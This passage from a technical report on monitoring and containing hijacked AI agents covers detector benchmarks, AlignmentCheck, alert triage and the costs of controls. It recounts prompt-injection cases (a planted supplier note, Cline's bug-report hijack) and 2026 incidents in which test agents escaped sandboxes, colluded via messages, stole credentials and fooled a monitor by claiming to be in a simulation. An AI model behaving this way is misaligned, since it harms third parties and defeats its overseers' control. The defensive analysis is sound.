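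Average recall also hides large differences between kinds of hijack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked their benchmark with a simple detector that found 55.4% of the attacks overall. It caught 88.0% of those in which every later step served the attacker, 23.1% of those in which the agent kept working and acted on the instruction later, and 8.2% of those in which the agent complied for one or two steps and then returned to its job. An accounts agent that emails one file to a stranger and then finishes the reconciliation belongs in the last group.

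### Innocent sessions that look suspicious

AgentDrift also contains 1,500 hard negatives, innocent sessions that resemble attacks. *DriftNet* (2026), a paper about a detector trained on the benchmark, gives the examples of a genuine security warning that the agent has to deal with and an audit address inside the user's organisation. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that even the language model they used to check their labels mistook these sessions for attacks.

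The tool-count detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary innocent sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. Its precision at 2% prevalence therefore depended on the mixture:

| Innocent sessions in the test | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the main test | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.039 |

Precision varies threefold here with the same detector and prevalence. For the accounts agent, hard negatives might include the month-end report to the external auditor or a supplier's genuine request to send invoices to a new address. A company with many such sessions should expect more false alerts than a benchmark suggests.

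The same effect appears in tests of other detectors. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests detectors for AI agents that employees have installed without permission. Two of them each flagged four of nine innocent programs, including every program designed to behave like an agent. The paper notes that precision depends on how many of these lookalikes the test contains. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), a baseline built on programs' requests to the operating system had perfect recall, flagging all 55 attack runs, but it also flagged 58 of 60 natural runs, so an alert gave the analyst almost no information.

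The tool-count detector also flagged 21.8% of sessions in which the agent read a planted instruction and refused it. Abbasi and colleagues left such sessions out of the precision figures above. Models rarely followed the planted web instructions that Khodayari and colleagues tested, so a real company may have many more resisted attacks than successful ones. The security team would want to know that a supplier's document contains a planted note, but it doesn't need to shut down an agent that ignored the note.

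### When the agent gets new tools

A detector that learned from known tools may perform badly when the agent gets new ones. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding a growing share of the tool names from already-trained detectors. The behaviour detector doesn't use tool names, so its AUROC stayed at 0.830. The tool-count detector fell from 0.879 to 0.787, and the sequence detector from 0.936 to 0.674.

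The sequence detector was therefore best and the behaviour detector worst when every tool was known, but this order reversed when every tool was unknown. The switch happened somewhere between 78% and 48% of tool calls using known tools, so the simplest detector may already be the better choice for an agent when about half its tools are new.

Most of the reversal came from inputs that were absent from the detectors' training data. The sequence detector represents any unfamiliar tool with a single "unknown" marker, but no training session contained an unfamiliar tool, so it never learned a useful value for the marker. The tool-count detector treats a session with only new tools as if it had no tool calls, which pushed the session's score towards "hijacked".

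The thresholds failed too. With every tool name hidden, the sequence detector flagged 73.7% of innocent sessions, up from 4.5%. Abbasi and colleagues fixed much of this by replacing a random fifth of the tool names with the "unknown" marker during training. The detector's AUROC then stayed at about 0.94 on known tools and fell only to 0.794 on unknown ones, and it never flagged more than 7.0% of innocent sessions.

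They also tried resetting the thresholds after moving the detectors to a new line of work with entirely new tools. Using 200 recent sessions, without knowing which were hijacked, they chose the threshold that restored the old number of alerts. This reduced the tool-count detector's false positives, but the sequence detector then caught only 12% to 27% of hijacks. Resetting the threshold brought back the number of alerts but not the detector's ability to tell hijacked sessions from normal ones.

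Hiding every tool is an extreme test, and the reversal between the two simpler detectors did not consistently appear in recorded runs from a second benchmark. Even so, a company that gives the accounts agent a new payment tool should test the detector again before relying on it.

### What text adds, and what random splits hide

Zavrak's May 2026 study of tool-call traffic found another way for tool names to mislead. Its main dataset contains 80 tasks, each of which several sessions attempt. If a researcher divides the sessions at random, the same task can appear in both the training set and the test set. A detector can then score well by memorising which tools go with which tasks. Zavrak measured the effect by comparing random splits with splits that kept every test task out of training:

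| Input | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, argument codes and response lengths | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The detector lost 25.8 points without the text, about two-thirds of its apparent advantage over guessing, but only 10.1 points with it. The text therefore adds more than a random split would suggest. OpenTelemetry's default settings omit this text, so a company using them has only the inputs that scored 0.640.

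How much a random split inflates the results depends on the data. Abbasi and colleagues found no clear change when they tested their detectors on new AgentDrift tasks, because all tasks in a domain draw on the same tools and tool names therefore identify the task less easily.

Elaborate models added little in Zavrak's study. The best result on new tasks, an AUROC of 0.975, came from a standard method that combines many decision trees. It caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of innocent sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, about 21% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same method caught 64.3% of attacks and flagged 27.4% of innocent sessions, which would reduce that share to about 5%.

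All the attacks in the main dataset targeted one language model, while the benign sessions came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned that model's writing style. Zavrak found no sign of this in the tool names and lengths, but could not rule it out for the text.

### Detectors that learned the benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues next tested the detectors they had trained on AgentDrift against AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. They used recorded runs of five models, with 2,294 successful hijacks and 392 innocent sessions. Every detector scored between 0.473 and 0.520, no better than guessing. The tool-count detector flagged 22.5% of the hijacked sessions and 22.4% of the innocent ones.

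New tools could account for part of this, since only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. But the full-text detector, which had been nearly perfect and did not depend on tool names, scored only 0.520. The same kinds of detector can also learn AgentDojo, scoring from 0.741 to 0.996 when the researchers trained them on some of its tasks and tested them on others.

The explanation seems to lie in how each benchmark was built. AgentDrift used a different template for each category of session, and the templates left traces in the wording. The text "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of ordinary innocent sessions and in under 5% of hijacked ones. Removing all the digits barely affected the full-text detector, because many other words also revealed the category.

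In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the innocent ones. A rule that just searched for those phrases would have an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also appeared in 94.7% of the unsuccessful attacks, so the rule detects attacks but reveals little about whether the agent obeyed them.

The two benchmarks differ in several other ways, including their tasks and their definition of a successful attack, so the study cannot isolate one cause of the failure. Still, it shows that a score near 1 on one benchmark is poor evidence that a detector will work on a company's own agent. For example, the supplier's note will not use AgentDrift's templates, and its author has no reason to use AgentDojo's phrases.

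### AlignmentCheck

One detector, AlignmentCheck, did carry over between the benchmarks. It is a language-model judge that compares an agent's actions with the user's request, and Abbasi and colleagues did not train it on either benchmark. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) described it in *LlamaFirewall* as "still experimental" when Meta released it, although Meta uses the wider LlamaFirewall system in production.

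Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes an agent that reads a poisoned travel blog while planning a beach holiday. The agent starts summarising the user's chat history to send to an outside site. Planning a holiday doesn't require this, so AlignmentCheck is meant to stop the agent before it sends anything. For the accounts agent, the equivalent question is whether emailing every supplier's invoices to a stranger helps to reconcile them.

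Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on finished sessions, with two different language models doing the judging. It flagged a session if it objected to any single step. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial one. The false alerts differed much more:

| Judging model and benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
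|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDojo | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Claude, AgentDojo | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.320 |
| Llama, AgentDrift | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| Claude, AgentDrift | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 |

With the open model, more than nine in ten alerts would be false at 2% prevalence. The commercial model did much better on AgentDojo, where about one alert in three would be right, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 59%. But the commercial model did worse than Llama on AgentDrift, so a company can't infer the false-positive rate on its own agent from either result.

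Long sessions probably make false alerts more likely, because the monitor can raise one at any step. AgentDrift's sessions average fewer than six steps. If mistakes were independent, Llama's 22.1% false-positive rate would mean an error on about 4% of steps, and at that rate a month-end job with 100 steps would almost certainly raise a false alert. Mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, but the company should still test the monitor on jobs as long as its real ones. If the company uses AlignmentCheck as Meta intended, each false alert also interrupts the agent during legitimate work.

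AlignmentCheck has an advantage because it judges what the agent does. It flagged only 6.3% of AgentDojo's unsuccessful attacks with Claude and 21.2% with Llama, while a full-text detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8%. Judging the agent's actions may also explain why AlignmentCheck transferred when the trained detectors did not, although the study cannot prove it. However, AlignmentCheck needs meaningful tool names. Hiding them lowered Llama's AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765.

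The results may be too favourable for two reasons. Meta evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo and may have refined AlignmentCheck's instructions with that benchmark in mind. A Llama model also wrote the AgentDrift sessions, which may make them easier for a Llama model to judge.

### Finished sessions and attackers who did not adapt

These figures all come from synthetic data (AgentDrift) or recordings of benchmark tasks (AgentDojo), not from a company's own traffic. One version of GPT-4o produced 81% of AgentDojo's hijacked sessions. AgentDojo also has only 392 innocent sessions, too few to show whether a detector has the very low false-positive rate needed when attacks are rare.

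Abbasi and colleagues scored sessions after they had ended, as did Zavrak. Their recall figures therefore measure the share of hijacks that a company would discover after the invoice file had been emailed out. To stop the email, the company would have to detect the hijack from a partial record, which is probably harder.

The attackers did not adapt to the detectors either, and only one of the eleven published evaluations tested attackers who did. Attackers can influence some of the features these detectors use, so recall against a determined attacker may be much lower.

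### Combining weak signals in a SIEM

Supporters of baselines can argue that no sensible security team would treat one detector's alert as proof of a hijack, because a SIEM can combine it with other evidence. A baseline that is right once in 13 alerts could still be useful as part of that evidence.

The arithmetic supports this up to a point. An alert from the tool-count detector multiplies the odds of a hijack by about four (0.771 ÷ 0.192). Suppose a company had three detectors with those error rates and their mistakes were independent:

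| Detectors that must agree | Recall | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 77% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Two | 59% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Three | 46% | 57% | 6% |

Requiring several detectors to agree raises precision quickly if their false alarms are independent, but it also misses more hijacks. In practice, false alarms often share a cause. At the end of the month, an accounts agent sends more emails, opens more files and runs for longer, so three detectors may all raise an alert over harmless work. A hijack that adds one email may trigger only one of them.

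*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tests better ways to combine signals in a simulated company with 200 employees and 35 sources of logs. One method gives each signal a weight that falls the more often its rule fires, then adds it to a running risk score for the person or machine concerned:

weight = signal's score ÷ (1 + firings per day ÷ 10)

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

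If two signals each score 0.6 and come from rules that fire once a day, each signal has a weight of about 0.55. Together they produce a risk of 0.79, above the alert threshold of 0.7. If the rules fire 50 times a day, each weight is 0.1 and the combined risk is only 0.19. The risk halves every six hours, so a signal would add almost nothing to the risk from another signal a week later.

The study measured how many attacks each method found while raising no more than ten false alarms a day:

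| Method | Attacks found |
|---|---|
| Behavioural baselines alone | 7% |
| Signals combined without weighting for rarity | 10% |
| Signals weighted for rarity | 49% |
| Hand-written rules with exceptions for known harmless activity | 52% |
| Those rules and baselines, combined across linked people and machines | 71% |

This is the best evidence here for the defender's reply, since the same baselines contribute far more in combination than alone. But well-maintained rules did slightly better than the basic weighted combination, so they account for some of the 71%. The simulation also made detection easier by supplying every log and all the information needed to link them. The best method's recall fell from 97% to 30% on attack types that the researcher added after tuning the rules. In real login records, the methods found the simulated attackers' activity within the limit only once. None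 of the attacks involved a hijacked AI agent.

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) provides field evidence from a Microsoft system that gathers alerts, events, UEBA results and threat intelligence into one timeline and looks for malicious activity that earlier alerts missed. The system uses UEBA results only to strengthen or weaken other evidence. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct.

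That precision is far above anything in the benchmark tests, but the system starts from incidents that other detectors have raised and Microsoft has prioritised. Attacks are much more common in that group than among all sessions, which by itself makes high precision easier to reach. If no other detector raises an alert about the accounts agent's email, this system has nothing to investigate. Customers also graded only some of the alerts, and their grades can't be used to count the attacks the system missed.

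If a baseline is very noisy, its alerts may not be linked with those of other detectors. *GraphWeaver* (2024) describes how Microsoft groups alerts into incidents. Microsoft's system links a detector's alerts with those of other detectors only if the detector produces less than 6% of all alerts and fewer than 20 a day across the organisation, among other conditions. At 2% prevalence, the tool-count detector would reach 20 alerts after about 100 sessions.

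For the accounts agent, the rule that joins three logs already combines signals. The company can estimate the rule's false-positive rate without waiting for an attack by running it over several months of old logs and checking the matches. If the rule matched one innocent session in 1,000 and caught 77% of hijacks, about 44% of its alerts would be correct even when only 0.1% of sessions were hijacked.

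## From an alert to stopping the agent

The accounts agent emailed the invoice file to a stranger at 09:41. If the rule that joins three logs raises its alert at 09:43, the file has already gone, but the agent is still working through the morning's documents. It still has a valid mailbox token, and the supplier's note is still in its context. How much more it does depends on how quickly the security team can stop it.

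### Deciding whether to act

The rule attaches its evidence to the alert, so the analyst can start by looking for an innocent explanation. Phoning the finance manager, whose job the agent was doing, should settle whether anyone asked for the email. Searching document 0932 for hidden text takes another minute.

Login and network records help show how far the problem extends. If only the agent's own machine has used mailbox token 18, the attacker is probably working through the agent alone. If another machine has used it, somebody has a copy of the token. The network records list anything the agent's machine has contacted besides the invoice folder, the ledger and the mail server.

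This works only if the logs identify both the agent and the person it was working for. In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk about Salesforce's agent platform, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) said their engineering logs at first recorded what had happened but not which person or agent had done it. Without that information, analysts could not tell a heavy user from a hijacked agent. A language model now also explains each alert in plain English. They chose a simple detection method partly so that the model could explain it accurately.

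The analyst doesn't need to be certain before pausing the agent, because delaying some invoices by mistake does less harm than giving an attacker more time.

### Pause, save, revoke, warn

To pause the agent, the harness stops running its tool calls but keeps the session. (Asking the agent to stop is not enough, as Yue found with her inbox.) The team can then follow the sequence in AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*:

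1. Save the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Revoke its credentials. On AWS, this means attaching a rule that denies everything to the agent's role, the identity that carries its permissions. The role itself stays in place for investigators to examine.
3. Notify the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a safe fallback instead of failing. New invoices could go to a clerk's queue, for example.

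The agent's saved state may hold evidence that exists nowhere else, such as an email it was about to send or a note it had stored for later sessions. AWS saves the state before revoking the credentials, so the agent could keep using them in the meantime unless it is paused first.

The team should also cancel any approval requests the agent has left open. Some gates can hold a request for months, so a clerk returning from holiday could approve one and release a second stolen file.

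AWS lists it as a mistake to kill the process but leave the credentials valid, because someone can restart the agent with the same identity and permissions. Many agents also run on a schedule, so the next run may start by itself, open the same folder and read the same note. An attacker who has copied the mailbox token can use it whether or not the agent is running.

### A hijacked agent at Cline

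In early 2026, the company behind Cline, an open-source coding tool, removed a compromised agent but missed a credential. The agent sorted bug reports that anyone could file on Cline's GitHub page, and it could run commands. An attacker put instructions in the title of a report, which led to the theft of credentials, including a token for publishing Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry of software packages.

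This timeline combines Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) with the accounts of two security researchers, Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, and Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*:

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan privately reports the weakness. Cline does not act on this or his later messages. |
| 28 January, 03:51 | The attacker files the report with the planted instruction, then closes it within about five minutes. |
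| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release job fails in unusual ways, which its logs record. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the agent and starts replacing credentials. |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that stolen credentials still work. He passes this on to Cline. |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old tokens. |
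| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes an altered release with a token that still works. |
| 17 February, about 19:30 | Cline has released a clean version and revoked the right token. |

The agent was gone 12 days after the apparent hijack, but the exposed token remained usable for another eight days because Cline had deleted the wrong token. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

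The altered release installed OpenClaw, the agent from Yue's case, and changed nothing else in the program. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. A less restrained attacker could have installed anything on those machines.

The logs did not shorten the response. The failed jobs were visible for about a week before Cline acted, and Khan pointed them out after checking the project's public logs himself. The logs were more useful afterwards, when Bargury recovered the deleted bug report from an independent archive of GitHub activity, which made it possible to date the hijack. The connection between that report and the stolen token is still an inference, though a strong one.

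Cline has stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and it now tests whether a revoked credential still works instead of relying on a management page. The accounts department can run the same test by trying to log in to the mailbox with token 18 after revoking it.

### Finding what else the agent touched

Once the accounts agent is stopped, the team searches for every session that read document 0932 and every use of token 18. It checks outgoing email, ledger entries, changes to suppliers' bank details, and any files or memory notes the agent wrote. It should also assume that every password or key the agent could read has been stolen, since a missing log entry is weak evidence that nobody copied it.

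Cline's audit is a reasonable model. It compared every release from the exposure period with the source code and build records, which the hijacked agent did not write.

The team can then remove the planted document, clear the affected memory, correct the ledger and issue new credentials. It should also fix whatever let the email through. If the clerk approved the email because the screen showed only a file name, new credentials will not prevent a repeat. Before restarting the agent on real invoices, the team can give it a harmless copy of the planted note and check that the gate holds the email.

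AWS recommends requiring several people to authorise a restart, so that pressure to clear the backlog doesn't lead anyone to restart the agent too early. It also recommends rehearsing the whole procedure every quarter.

### What to automate

AWS warns that manual quarantine can leave an affected agent running for hours. It recommends automatic containment above a set severity, with a manual override. A sensible division for the accounts agent depends on how easily the company can reverse each step:

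| Step | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the session and save its state | Software | The session can resume if the alert was false |
| Revoke the session's mailbox token | Software | The company can issue another in seconds |
| Revoke a credential that other systems share | A person | It could stop payroll or payments |
| Tell suppliers about a data loss | A person | The company cannot take the message back |
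| Restart the agent | Two people | An early restart could repeat the attack |

How reliable must an alert be to justify an automatic pause? Suppose a false pause costs $50 in delay and staff time, and waiting for an analyst lets a real hijack run for another hour at a cost of $2,000. Both figures are invented. If p is the chance that the alert is right, pausing automatically is cheaper when:

p × $2,000 > (1 − p) × $50

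This holds when p is above about 2.4%. When hijacks are rare, p is an estimated 44% for the joined rule and 0.4% for the tool-count detector, so only the joined rule qualifies. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, the detector would qualify too, but it would pause about a fifth of all sessions. Staff would probably switch it off, which the formula doesn't account for.

Attackers can also use automatic containment to cause disruption. Someone who learns what triggers a pause could send documents designed to stop the accounts agent every morning. Pausing one session is therefore a better automatic response than shutting down every agent in the department, unless several sessions raise alerts together.

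### A minute, an hour and a day

To estimate the time term of the damage model, suppose the planted note asks the agent to send each supplier's invoices in a separate email. The agent makes three tool calls a minute and needs three calls for each supplier, and there are 60 suppliers. Continuing losses, such as payments on false invoices, total $2,000 an hour. These numbers are also illustrative.

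| Time until containment | Tool calls | Suppliers' files sent | Continuing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 | 1 | $33 |
| 1 hour | 180 | 60 | $2,000 |
| 12 hours | 2,160 | 60 | $24,000 |
| 1 day | 4,320 | 60 | $48,000 |

No files are left after an hour. Containment later that day still limits the continuing loss, but it is too late to save any invoices. Only software could plausibly respond within a minute, and in this example the alert itself took two minutes.

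Some monitoring is far slower than that. Rittinghouse and Huang's talk describes a system on Salesforce's platform that scores sessions in batches, so detection takes 12 to 24 hours. If the accounts agent depended on a system like this, all 60 files would be gone before anyone received an alert. The system covers 55,000 customer organisations and more than 12,000 agents active on a given day. The talk is also the original source of the widely quoted figure that about 1.8 million prompts a day on the platform produce fewer than 30 alerts that need investigation.

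Thirty alerts a day is a manageable number for a security team, but it does not measure how well the system detects attacks, because a detector that missed every attack could also raise thirty alerts a day. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* does not report how many attacks the system missed or what share of its alerts were correct. The Salesforce team was still building a process to score its past alerts.

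The team planned to start scoring sessions while they run. If a session went far enough outside normal behaviour, software would end it, revoke its token or lock down the agent without waiting for an analyst. Salesforce intended to test this against its own simulated attackers before giving it to customers.

### Agents that left their test environments

The most detailed public records of slow detection come from incidents at AI companies in 2026, in which agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into real systems while trying to complete the tests. No outsider had hijacked the agents, but the incidents are still useful evidence about monitoring because the companies had extensive records and skilled security staff.

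At OpenAI, agents in training and testing left messages for each other on an internal service that supplied software packages. Some of the agents later broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to their tests. Press accounts differ on how long this went unnoticed. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that staff did not notice for weeks, while Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* describes months of undetected communication.

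According to OpenAI's technical report, the first message dates from 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity about two weeks later, around 26 May. The messages continued into July, so the activity lasted about two months. In early July, leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance.

OpenAI then missed a chance to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a test in which agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before.

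The service failed late on 4 July, and an investigation the next day found the intrusion. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, much as AWS advises. It rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI had removed the agents' access but had not dealt with the behaviour that led them to seek it, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

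The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to holding administrator access across several groups of machines. A batch system with a delay of 12 to 24 hours might have raised its first alert only after they had that access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 7,677 reconstructed actions for 11 July, more than five a minute. Many agents shared that work, so the accounts agent's three calls a minute is a fairly high pace for a single agent.

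OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. Part of their access came from a signing key that other agents had stolen on 13 July and left in storage. Anyone with the key could make new administrator credentials, so revoking individual tokens would not have been enough.

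On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

### Who noticed, and after how long

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a language model sorted the company's security signals and that several signals together revealed the attack. The company detected it within five days of the first command on its machines.

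The company also used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to an open model on its own hardware, and it advises other defenders to have one ready before they need it.

Anthropic found its incidents only after reading OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 stored test runs on 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity tests that day and identified three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic already had the transcripts, but acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything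 when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

That review missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic (2026) found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting records for an outside investigator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

| Activity | Began | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between OpenAI's agents | 12 May | An internal team, around 26 May | About 2 weeks |
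| Administrator access to OpenAI's package service | 26 June | Responders investigating an outage, 5 July | 9 days |
| Commands on Hugging Face's machines | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 5 days at most |
| The same intrusion | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | Anthropic's review, 24 July | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | At least 6 months |

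One of Anthropic's incidents also shows the limits of quick containment, which cannot take back credentials that have already leaked. A Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's systems.

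### What the companies changed

After attackers moved through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and to page them at any hour in the most severe cases. It expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, responders would probably have stopped the test after the 27 June alert. OpenAI is also building software to end a test when nobody answers the page, and tools to stop all agents of a given type at once.

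OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their use of monitors that read an agent's written reasoning along with its actions. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face intrusion. The company tested the monitor on an incident it had already studied, so the result may overstate how well the monitor would catch a new one.

In Anthropic's tests on its own incidents, its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

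## What the controls cost

To price the controls, suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, a small share of them by the accounts agent. Most of the inputs are assumptions, so readers with better numbers can substitute their own.

| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 1,000 a day, every day | Assumed |
| Requests that reach a person | 100 a day | Assumed |
| Hijacks | 10 a year, 8 of which reach a gate | Assumed, as in the rough model of damage |
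| Staff cost | $60 an hour, or $1 a minute | Assumed |
| Sorting out a refused legitimate action | 10 minutes | Assumed |
| Investigating an alert | 10 minutes | Assumed |
| Calls an automatic reviewer checks | 20 a session | Assumed |
| Steps recorded | 64 a session | Measured in one agent run |

The budget leaves out setup, such as adding logging to each agent and writing the first rules.

### Reviewers, refusals and waiting

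*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports median decision times of 16.3 seconds per request with a short description and 33.2 seconds with the Cumulative Consent Ledger. At those speeds, reviewing 100 requests a day would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the ledger, though a few slow decisions would raise both totals. A reviewer who approves everything on sight could finish in two or three minutes, so a very low review time is a warning sign.

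The ledger's extra 28 minutes a day cost about $10,300 a year. If its results carried over to real work, it would stop about 2.5 more of the eight harmful requests each year than the short description would, at roughly $4,200 for each additional request stopped.

Refusing legitimate requests costs more than reading does. Participants refused 8.3% of legitimate requests with the short description and 14.2% with the ledger. At those rates, the company's reviewers would wrongly refuse about 8 requests a day with the short description or 14 with the ledger, and sorting them out would take 83 or 142 minutes. Including this work raises the cost of each additional harmful request stopped to about $12,800. That is still below the $30,000 the rough model assigns to one irreversible act, but the margin is much smaller. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, which probably made participants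 more willing to refuse, so real refusal costs may be lower.

An automatic gate also stops legitimate work. In the study, agents lost four of 120 runs to the monitor. At that rate, somebody at this company would have to finish 33 sessions a day by hand. If each took ten minutes, that would be five and a half hours of work a day.

How long a request waits depends on whether the reviewer is at a desk. If each request waits 15 minutes, agents are idle for a total of 25 hours a day. An idle agent costs almost nothing, because the harness can store the call and run other sessions, but the delay becomes expensive when a person needs the result. If a tenth of those idle hours hold somebody up, the company loses 2.5 hours of staff time a day, or $150, more than five times the cost of reading the short descriptions.

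### The reported 25% gain in output

Approval prompts may reduce output. Anthropic reported in August that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, users of the feature ship about 25% more pull requests. Fewer interruptions are a plausible explanation, since an agent that doesn't stop for approval can work through lunch or overnight.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of auto mode, because users chose whether to adopt it. Developers who already produced a lot of code with agents had the most to gain from fewer interruptions, and they would probably have shipped more than other users anyway. A team might also have switched on auto mode at the start of a busy project or along with a better model. The announcement doesn't state whether the 25% compares adopters with other users or with their own earlier work. Pull requests also vary in size, and an agent left alone may split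 the same work into more of them.

A company could get a better estimate by randomly choosing which teams get auto mode first, then comparing how much code from each team is still in use a month after merging. Anthropic's rollout offers a weaker natural experiment. Auto mode became the default on most subscription plans on 14 August but stayed optional for Enterprise customers for a while, so an analyst could compare how output changed in the two groups, whether or not users kept the default.

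Even a tenth of the reported gain, 2.5%, would matter to a software team because it equals 12 extra minutes of output per developer in an eight-hour day. The figure has little bearing on the accounts agent, whose output depends on how many invoices arrive.

### Tokens and delay for an automatic reviewer

In August, Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the tokens its auto mode classifier uses. According to the personal blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the charge ended in September for Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through its API or a large cloud service. A company that builds its own reviewer must still pay for the model.

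Suppose the reviewer receives 5,000 tokens of earlier user messages and tool calls with each check, plus 200 new ones. Most of the input is the same as in the previous check, so the model's provider can store it and charge less for reading it again. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 4.7 per million tokens as $0.50 for stored input, $6.25 for storing new input for five minutes, and $25 for output. The cost of one check is then:

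- 5,000 stored tokens: $0.0025
- 200 new tokens: $0.0013
- a one-word answer: almost nothing
- a second look with 500 tokens of reasoning, at $0.015, for the 8.5% of calls that the quick first stage flags: $0.0013 on average

Checking a call with a model costs about half a cent, compared with 27 cents for a person who spends 16.3 seconds on it. Checking 20 calls in each of 1,000 sessions a day costs about $100. The provider deletes stored input after five minutes without use, so a check after a longer pause costs several times more.

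The cost is different if the reviewer is an agent that investigates before it answers. In the benchmark study, an agent looked for flaws in test questions at an average cost of about $0.60 per question. Reviewing approval requests is a different task, but if each one cost the same to investigate, the agent would cost slightly more than a person using the ledger.

The delay from automated checks is easier to tolerate than the wait for a person's approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the possible effect on speed as small. The slowest language-model judge in Advani's tests would add about 18 seconds to a job with 20 checks.

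Mistaken blocks add retries. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure can't establish that, because it doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones. If errors were independent and occurred at the 0.4% false-positive rate from Anthropic's own traffic, a session with 26 reviewed calls would have about a 10% chance of a mistaken block even if the agent did nothing wrong. Real sessions can easily be that long. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found more than nine user requests in an average session and about 11 tool calls per request, although many of those would skip the classifier.

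### Analyst hours and the alert threshold

The ten minutes allowed for each alert fall between UnderDefense's figure and OpenAI's. UnderDefense, a security monitoring company, advertises about two minutes from alert to triage, but its service uses AI agents to investigate the alerts. OpenAI sets a 30-minute limit for establishing that an alert is false.

With ten hijacks a year among 365,000 sessions, practically every alert is false, so the false-positive rate alone determines the workload. This table applies the error rates that Abbasi and colleagues measured on AgentDrift to the company's 1,000 daily sessions. It shows AlignmentCheck at two thresholds, both with the open Llama model. The last row uses the illustrative rates given earlier for the rule that joins three logs, which are one false match per 1,000 sessions and 77% of hijacks caught.

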